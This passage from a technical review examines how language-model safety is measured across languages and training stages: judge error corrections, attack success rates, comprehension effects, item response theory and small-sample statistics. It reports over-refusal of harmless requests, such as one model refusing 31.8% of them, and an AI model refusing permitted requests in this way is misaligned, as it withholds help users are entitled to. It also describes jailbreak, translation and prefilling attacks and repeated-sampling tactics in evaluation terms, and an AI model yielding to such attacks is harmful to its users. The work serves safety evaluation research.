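Measuring with the judge multiplies every such reduction by s − f, which is 0.88 in English and 0.55 in Swahili. A true drop of 10 points is therefore measured as 8.8 points in English and 5.5 points in Swahili.

Relative reductions are more reliable if there are no false positives. The observed rate is then s times the true rate, and dividing the later rate by the earlier one cancels s. False positives add to the observed rate and don't cancel. In the Swahili example, they would keep the observed rate at 5% even if training had removed all the harm.

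Solving the first equation for T gives the correction:

$$T = \frac{O-f}{s-f}$$

For Swahili, this turns 16.0% back into 20% and 10.5% back into 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs answers in each language that fluent speakers have labelled by hand. The harmful answers give an estimate of s and the harmless ones an estimate of f. Small samples aren't enough when harm is rare. If the researcher estimates the Swahili false-positive rate at 3% or 7% instead of 5%, the corrected rate after training becomes 13.2% or 6.6% instead of 10%. Estimating f to within two percentage points takes about 450 harmless answers.

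Finding enough harmful answers is harder. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, someone would have to read about 5,000 to find 100. A cheaper option is to label one sample of the answers that the judge flagged and another of those it passed:

$$T = Op + (1-O)m$$

Here p is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and m is the share of passed answers that are harmful. In the Swahili example, p is 75% and m is about 9.5% before training, which again gives a harmful rate of 20%. After training, p is about 57% and m is about 4.5%. The judge has not changed, but harmful answers have become rarer, which changes both p and m, so the researcher has to label new samples after training.

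The first correction can reuse the same s and f only if training doesn't change the kind of mistakes the judge makes, which isn't a safe assumption. When Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model in six languages, its harm rate fell from 30.8% to 14.4% according to GPT-4 and from 56.7% to 30.5% according to native speakers. Fitting both pairs with the same s and f would require a false-positive rate of about −5%, which is impossible. Sampling error may explain some of this, but the harmful answers that remained after training may also have been subtler and easier for GPT-4 to miss.

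### Are judges less accurate outside English?

Safety classifiers often do worse outside English, but the size of the drop depends on both the classifier and the test. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers by F1, a score up to 100 that combines precision and recall. On the MultiJail test set, MD-Judge scored 91.2 in English and 38.5 in other languages, while Llama Guard 3 fell only from 79.9 to 78.1. The researchers' own classifier, also called PolyGuard and built for 17 languages, fell from 93.9 to 86.4. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, Llama Guard 3 fell much further, from 60.8 to 25.7.

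The correction can't use these scores directly, because F1 doesn't give the sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. In addition, MultiJail consists of requests, and a classifier that recognises a harmful request may still misclassify the answer.

Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Kumar and colleagues had three people label each text in a sample from 16 languages as harmful or safe. Agreement averaged 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The majority label nearly always matched between the English text and its translation, so the disagreement was mostly about what counts as harmful. One native speaker's labels are therefore not enough to measure a judge's accuracy.

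Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two human evaluators on 30 answers per language. Agreement was 1.00 in Swahili and 0.73 in Chinese. Native speakers assessed the Chinese answers, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for Swahili and may have missed the same things as the judge. The higher agreement therefore does not show that the judge understands Swahili better. Thirty answers would also contain few harmful ones unless the model was very unsafe.

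Changing the judge can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) as much as changing the model. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o mini's average ASR across ten languages rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase of only 3.1 points but nearly half of the original rate.

The judge's instructions also affect how well it performs. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of instructing four judges in 27 languages. An instruction that helped one judge could make another worse, and results were less stable in low-resource languages. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in seven languages, the gap between the best and worst instructions averaged 1.0 to 1.5 points in English, Spanish and Norwegian, but 4.2 in Urdu. Neither study was specifically about safety, but both give researchers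 a reason to keep the judge and its instructions the same and still check the judge's accuracy in each language.

How researchers measure safety can also change which model looks safer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but those in the middle changed rank, and one model tuned for finance spanned nine positions. If a model ranks fifth in an English study and eighth in a Hindi study that used another benchmark, the change of benchmark alone may explain the difference. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) found seven pairs whose order reversed between languages when model judges did the scoring.

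### A low rate may mean that the model didn't understand

A model that can't write Yoruba can't write a useful harmful answer in Yoruba. If unintelligible answers do no harm, then:

$$\text{ASR} = u \times h$$

u is the share of answers that people can understand, and h is the share of those that are harmful. Suppose u is 95% in English and 40% in Yoruba, and h is 20% in both languages. The ASR is then 19% in English and 8% in Yoruba. Training now halves h in both languages and also raises u in Yoruba to 80%. The English ASR falls to 9.5%, while the Yoruba one stays at 8%. The training seems to have failed in Yoruba, although an answer that makes sense there is now half as likely to be harmful. Users still face as many harmful answers as before, so both numbers matter. Something similar may have happened to the smaller Olmo model in Amharic, where safety training raised the ASR.

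*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends reporting how often a model understands the request alongside any measure of harm. Aya 101, a multilingual assistant, understood Yoruba poorly even though Yoruba was in its training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash had high comprehension and a low attack success rate in all three languages tested, so a model can understand a language and still be safe in it.

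Counting only intelligible answers doesn't make reductions in two languages fully comparable. If a model responds intelligibly only to short, simple requests in Yoruba, the Yoruba answers that are counted come from an easier set of requests than the English ones.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three models on 50 harmful requests translated into low-resource languages. One scoring procedure, which looks for phrases typical of refusals, counted 144 of the 150 attempts as successful. A fine-tuned classifier counted 94, and a third procedure counted only 4. Many answers contained neither a refusal nor any help. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers reviewed just translated the request back into English. Translation was the most or least successful of the study's eight attacks, depending on the scoring procedure.

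The language of the answer can also hide harm. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), attacks on Punjabi requests succeeded much more often when the model had to reply in English. One likely reason is that the model could express harmful content more clearly in English than in Punjabi.

But incomprehension doesn't explain every low rate. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. They used another model to check whether Grok had failed to understand the low-resource languages, and found that it had in only 2.2% of cases. After correcting for these cases, the English ASR was still 6 to 9 points above the rate in each low-resource language.

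### Different starting rates

Reducing the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20% prevents ten times as many of them as reducing it from 4% to 2%, although both halve the rate. The absolute drop is more useful for estimating how much harm users avoid, while the relative drop shows how much of the original problem remains.

Training that is equally effective in two languages can still give different relative reductions. Many statistical models treat an improvement in safety as a constant change in the log-odds, log(T/(1 − T)), where T is the rate of harmful outputs. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a rate of 50% to about 27%, 10% to 3.9%, and 2% to 0.7%, which are relative reductions of 46%, 61% and 63%. A study should therefore report the rates before and after training for each language, so that readers can compare them in more than one way.

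Toxicity scores raise a further problem, because the same score can mean different things in different languages. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, found that Perspective API scores differed significantly between languages even for simple toxic sentences that are easy to translate. They therefore reported the change relative to the original model:

$$A' = \frac{A-B}{B}$$

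The relative change in a score is (A − B)/B, where B is the score before the intervention and A the score afterwards, so −0.5 means that the score halved. One study tested two methods that steer the base model mGPT while it generates text. Its measure was the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. In six high-resource languages, the method that consults stored examples of toxic and harmless comments lowered this average from 0.37 to 0.23, a reduction of 38%. The reduction was 55% in Spanish but only 23% in Portuguese.

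Dividing each reduction by its starting score removes the API's scoring difference between two languages only if the scores differ by a constant factor. Suppose toxicity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in both languages, but the API adds 0.10 to every score in one of them. The scores there fall from 0.50 to 0.30, so the measured reduction is 40% instead of 50%. A judge's false positives have the same effect. The Portuguese result could therefore reflect a weaker method, a less accurate classifier or both.

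Translation can also lower the starting rate. The *PolygloToxicityPrompts* benchmark uses text from the web partly because translated prompts draw less toxicity from models than text originally written in the language. Translated tests may therefore be a poor guide to toxicity in everyday use. Pozzobon and colleagues found that translated examples reduced toxicity slightly more than original ones, by an average of 38% compared with 33%. But they had also translated the test prompts from English, which may have favoured methods that used translated examples.

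A method can't reduce a rate of harmful outputs that is already zero. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested 30 models that can act through software tools, using the same scenarios in English and four other languages. When given instructions that stressed ethics, 14 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 had the same rate in both, mostly zero. The equal rates don't show that those 12 models are equally safe in both languages, because the rates might differ in harder scenarios.

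An average across models can also hide large differences. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took a harmful action in 1.2% of the English requests it completed and 40.2% of the Hindi ones. That one model would raise the average gap across 30 models by 1.3 points even if the other 29 had no gap. *Lumen-bench* therefore compares each model with itself across languages, then counts how many got worse.

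Chance alone can create large gaps between languages, especially when a study compares only the best and the worst. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) simulated ten language varieties with the same true error rate of 10%. The expected gap between the best and worst was 9.2 points with 100 cases per variety and 4.6 points with 400. Resampling the data to put a confidence interval around the gap didn't help, because the best-minus-worst gap can't be negative and the interval never included zero. Reporting each language's rate with its own interval and number of cases is safer.

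Reductions are noisier than single rates because each one combines two measured rates. With 200 separate requests before training and 200 after, a drop from 20% to 10% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such drops in different languages has a margin of about 10 points. Using the same requests before and after usually narrows these margins, but detecting small differences between languages still takes many requests.

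### Over-refusal in each language

Equal reductions in ASR can come from different changes in behaviour. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones in both English and Swahili. In English, training teaches the model to recognise and refuse half of the harmful requests it used to answer, and over-refusal stays at 5%. In Swahili, the model starts refusing a random half of all the requests it used to answer, harmful or harmless. ASR falls to 10% in both languages, but over-refusal in Swahili rises to 52.5%.

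An English over-refusal test wouldn't reveal this, just as it would have missed the smaller Olmo model's extra refusals in Swahili. Researchers should therefore measure over-refusal in every language where they report a drop in ASR, ideally with harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

The comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues shows how much the refusal rate on harmless requests matters. GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 both had an average ASR of 0.4% on translated HarmBench requests, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless requests and Qwen3.5 only 3.5%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since many of the "harmless" labels are doubtful. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS, which could bias that model's scores. But Qwen3.5's results show that a model can reach an ASR this low on this test without refusing so many harmless requests.

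Judges can also misclassify refusals. If a judge often labels hedged but useful Thai answers as refusals, measured over-refusal in Thai will be too high. The same correction works, but s and f must then describe how well the judge recognises refusals, and they can't be estimated from a sample labelled only for harm.

### Separating the causes of a language gap

Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate several of these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board can use it to tell whether a student did badly or just got a hard paper. Here the language models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L is:

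$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(R_{jL} - H_{iL})\big), \qquad R_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad H_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

R_{jL} is how robust the model is in that language, and H_{iL} is how hard the request is there. As in the DPO loss, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ_j is the model's general robustness, and δ_{jL} is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L.
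- β_i is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is how much harder requests are in language L for models in general.
- τ_{iL} is any extra difficulty that this particular request has in this language, such as one caused by a mistranslation.
- α_i is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For a request with α of 1 and β of 0, a model with θ of 2 responds safely 88% of the time in English. If γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 82%, and if a bad translation also adds a τ of 1, it falls to 62%. An ordinary ASR would combine the two effects into one number.

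One model's answer to one request can't show which term is responsible, so the method relies on patterns across the whole dataset, here 1.9 million responses in ten languages. If nearly every model does worse in Swahili, γ best explains the difference. If only one model does worse, δ best explains it. If many models do worse on one request in Swahili but not on others, the difference is attributed to τ.

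This still leaves some ambiguity, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount changes nothing. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed equally difficult across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also biased the fit toward small values of τ for the other requests.

The 61 configurations covered 16 models from five companies, with most models run at several levels of output randomness. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting each model once gave a similar share, 6 of 16. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, though partly in different models. This agrees with Llama's results on MSafeTemp and is good evidence that English isn't always the safest language.

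After accounting for γ, 44% of the non-anchor requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about physical acts such as theft tended to have larger values of τ than those about discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although the worst translations caused some of the extreme values.

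The full model predicted unseen results better than simple averages, even for a language it hadn't been fitted on. But for a new family of models, using the average for each request and language worked slightly better. The method also depends heavily on the anchors. In simulations where half the requests had a language-specific gap and the gaps ran equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable. When all the gaps made requests harder, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. With a mixture of gaps like the one in the real data, 27% were unsuitable.

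Anchors may be easier to find in some subjects than in others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that science questions kept their relative difficulty across languages better than other questions, though the questions tested knowledge, not safety.

The study compared finished models and didn't measure the effect of safety training. But a researcher could treat a model before and after training as two models tested on the same requests. The terms for the requests and the language would stay the same, so any improvement would have to appear in θ or δ. A change in δ would show that training helped more in one language than in English. This works only if training doesn't make particular test requests easier, as it might if they resembled the training examples.

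However, the formula has no term for the judge's mistakes. If GPT-5.2 misses half the harm in Swahili, models will look safer in Swahili, and the fit will probably make it seem like an easier language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found only a weak overall link between the size of τ and disagreement among their three judges, although the judges disagreed nearly twice as often on the 100 most extreme cases as on the rest. Even when the judges agree, they could all be missing the same Swahili slang.

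## What makes a comparison of pre-training and later training fair?

The headline results for the two approaches look easy to rank. With SafeLM's pre-training measures, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, a relative reduction of 78%. When Li and colleagues trained mGPT with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on English pairs, the chance of toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, a relative reduction of 92%. But this doesn't show that DPO works better, because the two results have almost nothing in common:

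| | SafeLM | mGPT with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Harmful answers to requests | Prompts with at least one toxic text in 25 |
| Languages | English | 17 |
| Model behind the higher figure | Standard pre-training plus refusal training | Base model with no safety training |
| Time of the test | After further training on school mathematics | Straight after DPO |
| Text generation | SafeBeam for the lower figure only | The same random sampling for both figures |

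The choice of metric alone can reverse the ranking of DPO and SafeLM. In the same mGPT experiment, DPO reduced the average toxicity score by 77%, from 0.121 to 0.028, and the average score of the most toxic continuation per prompt by 69%, from 0.502 to 0.157. On either measure, DPO would rank behind SafeLM's 78% reduction.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Absolute and relative reductions can point in different directions even for one method. These are the reductions from SafeLM's pre-training recipe under ordinary decoding, worked out from the ASRs that Maini and colleagues reported:

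| Stage | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.3 | 35 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.9 | 56 |
| After school mathematics | 15.8 | 41 |

The recipe prevents the fewest harmful answers just after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though its relative reduction is largest at that point. Two methods can therefore be compared fairly only if both start from the same model.

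### What has to stay the same

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must represent quantities that are worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. As a medical analogy, they say a new drug should not be judged by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among patients on the old treatment.

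A fair comparison estimates how much safer a model would be if its developer acted to reduce harmful outputs during pre-training instead of later and changed nothing else.

Both models need the same architecture and the same training text in the same order, apart from the intervention. Otherwise one may look safer only because it is too weak to write a useful harmful answer. Korbak and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions by fine-tuning checkpoints from the ordinary run on the same batches, in the same order, as the model trained with labels from the start. But they restarted the learning-rate schedule, as people usually do for fine-tuning, so the sizes of the updates still differed.

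Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. Korbak and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method, while Minder and colleagues fine-tuned every version at one rate. Both choices are defensible, but Li and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further and made the text less fluent, so a team could improve its toxicity score just by accepting worse text.

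Later training has to be identical too, which is difficult when a pre-training method depends on SFT data that matches it. Maini and colleagues gave the models with the harmfulness tag some tagged SFT answers that the other models didn't get. The tagged models might have stopped using the tag without those answers, but adding them made the SFT data differ between the models.

A good way to make the comparison fair is to test every pre-training version with both kinds of SFT data. Minder and colleagues did this and found that the early reflections helped in moral dilemmas only when followed by matching SFT answers. The match mattered much less for attacks and constitution questions.

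Researchers should compare methods using equal amounts of safety data, or at least report how much computation each method used. SafeLM's corpus contained more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, whereas DPO on mGPT used 24,576 pairs and took less than 12 hours. Using equal amounts of data would show whether timing matters, but a developer choosing a method needs a comparison at equal computation. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate the reflections and about 160 to generate the SFT answers. They could have generated about 80 times as many SFT answers with the same computation, although their own tests suggest that extra safety examples would have helped little. SafeBeam also adds computation to every answer, whereas a developer only has to produce pre-training data once, however many assistants they build on the base model.

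Decoding and the number of attempts need to match as well. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%. The attack with the higher score got 392 answers to each request and its rival got one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a Llama 2 assistant 50 times each, with very random sampling and no attack at all, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge. (Many of the requests weren't really harmful, which probably raised both figures.)

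The measured reduction in harmful outputs also depends on the number of answers sampled per prompt. Suppose training halves the chance that any one answer is harmful, from 10% to 5%. With 25 independent answers per prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer falls from 93% to 72%, a relative reduction of only 22%. A decoding method that works with only one of the models, such as SafeBeam, belongs in a separate comparison.

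Base models and assistants should get prompts in the same format. Minder and colleagues report in their appendix that they replaced the chat format with plain text and put five factual questions and answers before the test prompt. Every version of the model became much easier to attack, and those trained on reflections lost the most resistance, although their choices in moral dilemmas barely changed. If a researcher tests a base model in plain text and an assistant in its chat format, some of the difference in results will come from the format. Giving both models the same plain-text examples would remove that problem, as long as the researcher also tests the assistant in the format people use.

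The judge has to miss harm and raise false alarms at the same rates for both models, for the same reason that it has to do so in two languages. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. It still labels 60% of the first model's answers harmful and 46% of the second's, because it raises more false alarms with the first and misses more harm in the second. Base models often ramble and assistants often hedge, so a judge could easily make different mistakes on them.

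A fair comparison also measures side effects. After DPO, mGPT's perplexity (a score that rises as text becomes less natural) rose from 18.7 to 23.7, so some of the drop in toxicity may have come from worse text. In the timing experiment by Sam and colleagues, average accuracy on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain their safety results. For assistants, over-refusal is an equally important side effect to measure.

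Finally, two runs of the same recipe can produce models that differ by chance. If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 11 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. With five runs of each recipe, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Li and colleagues ran DPO five times. Repeating pre-training takes much more compute, but it is feasible with small models. Minder and colleagues used about 790 GPU-hours for each of their smaller pre-training runs and 6,300 for each larger one, so eight small runs take about as much compute as one large run.

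### Removing text without changing the batches

Filtering makes it hard to keep the training text the same. If a developer deletes harmful documents, every later document moves forward, and the batches no longer match those used for the unfiltered model. The developer also has to train on less text or fill the gap. Korbak and colleagues repeated the documents that passed the filter, so their filtered model never saw the removed documents and saw the remaining ones more often than the ordinary model did.

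Masking the loss on harmful documents avoids this, because they stay in the batches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a harmful document}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting every m_t to 1 gives ordinary pre-training. Minder and colleagues used the m_t method for their filtered version, so it processed the same documents in the same order as the ordinary version.

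Masked text can still influence the model if it serves as context for other text. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, where a harmful document could affect the predictions for the next one. To prevent this, Minder and colleagues put each harmful document in its own sequence. They also kept the model from using a reflection as context for the text after it, and numbered that text's positions as if the reflection weren't there. The model therefore predicted the rest of the document from the same context as in the ordinary version.

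The one remaining difference is that the filtered version learned from about 472 billion tokens instead of 500 billion, because the masked documents contained 27.6 billion. A third model with a random 5.5% of harmless text masked would show whether this difference matters. Masking also saves no computation, because the model still has to process the masked text, so it is more useful for experiments than for practical filtering.

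### A two-by-two experiment

To compare early and late methods, a researcher can train four models: one with neither method, one with only the early method, one with only the late method, and one with both. All four should get ordinary SFT so that they can answer requests in the same chat format. The two that use the late method also get safety examples, and the other two get the same number of extra harmless examples. The ASRs below are invented.

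| Model | ASR after post-training (%) | ASR after school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 42 |
| Pre-training measures only | 25 | 27 |
| Safety post-training only | 6 | 36 |
| Both | 3 | 20 |

Each method has two effects, one without the other method and one with it. In percentage points, the reductions are:

| Reduction from | After post-training | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
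| Pre-training measures, without safety post-training | 15 | 15 |
| Pre-training measures, with safety post-training | 3 | 16 |
| Safety post-training, without pre-training measures | 34 | 6 |
| Safety post-training, with pre-training measures | 22 | 7 |

The interaction is the amount by which one method changes the effect of the other:

$$I = (A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{both}}) - (A_{\text{neither}} - A_{\text{pre}})$$

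Each A is the ASR of the model named. Immediately after post-training, I is (6 − 3) − (40 − 25), or −12 points, so the pre-training measures lower the ASR much less when the model also has safety post-training. Some overlap is unavoidable because the separate reductions add up to 49 points, which is more than the starting ASR of 40%.

In relative terms, the same numbers suggest the opposite, because the pre-training measures lower the ASR by 38% without safety post-training and by 50% with it. The measures roughly halve the odds (harmful answers divided by other answers) in both cases, so there is almost no interaction in terms of odds. A researcher could use these four rates to argue that the methods overlap, strengthen each other or work independently. Papers should therefore report all four rates, not just an interaction.

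Safety post-training alone looks far better than the pre-training measures alone, with an ASR of 6% against 25%, but after training on school mathematics it looks worse, with 36% against 27%. Which ranking matters more depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights. Repeating the test with a few safety examples mixed into the mathematics data would show whether the pre-training measures still add anything when a developer uses that simple remedy.

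The SafeLM experiments don't cover all four combinations, because every assistant had refusals in its SFT data. The base models had none, but they were given a different test. Minder and colleagues came closer by including SFT data with no safety examples. Li, Tang and colleagues trained all four combinations for their written safety judgements. Their results for the prefilling attack give an interaction of +11.5 points, because the early judgements helped only when SFT included them too.

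### Why rates near zero can't separate methods

A test with 200 prompts says little about the difference between two very safe models. The usual margin of error fails completely if none of the answers is harmful, because it gives a range from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the Wilson formula:

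$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no harmful answers, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 200 prompts, that is 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors, similarly reports an upper limit of 2.1% for a model with no observed failures.

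| Harmful answers out of 200 | ASR (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 to 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.4 to 6.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.5 to 10.2 |

If one model gives four harmful answers and another gives none, that is only weak evidence that the second is safer. If two equally safe models gave four harmful answers between them, all four would come from the same model about one time in eight. A split of six to none would be reasonable evidence of a difference, since it would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

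In the invented experiment, adding pre-training measures to safety post-training lowered the ASR from 6% to 3%. With 200 separate prompts per model, the margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4 points, so the test can't show that the measures helped. A researcher would need about 750 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. For the same chance of detecting the gap between the SafeLM experiment's two models just after SFT, which had ASRs of 1.6% and 0.7%, they would need about 2,200 per model. For a drop from 40% to 25%, they would need only about 150. Using harder attacks that raise the ASRs well above zero may help more than adding easy prompts.

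A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so sampling five answers to each of 200 prompts doesn't provide 1,000 independent results. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, which tests how models play games, also used repeated trials that weren't independent. Accounting for this made the uncertainty intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

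### How the main studies compare

The table shows how far five of the main studies meet these conditions. A dash means the condition doesn't apply, usually because the study tested only base models.

| Condition | Korbak and colleagues | Maini and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and pre-training text, apart from the intervention | Nearly; new learning-rate schedule for late models | Partly; same model, different text | Partly; same model and number of tokens | Nearly; more steps in the midtraining versions | Yes; same base model before and after DPO |
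| Same post-training | – | Nearly; extra tagged answers for some models | Yes | Yes | – |
| Same amount of safety data early and late | No | No | No | Yes, for early against midtraining | – |
| Same decoding and number of attempts | Yes, apart from the "good" token | Not for the 8.4% result | Yes, within each decoding method | Yes | Yes |
| Same prompt format for base models and assistants | – | No | No | No | – |
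| Tests of general ability or fluency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test of over-refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of the uncertainty estimates | Repeated attacks and fine-tuning runs | Not stated | Repeated answers | Different test prompts | Five DPO runs |
| Safety test after benign fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Tried reinforcement learning but left out the results | No | No | No | No |
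| More than one language | No | No | No | No | Yes, 17 |
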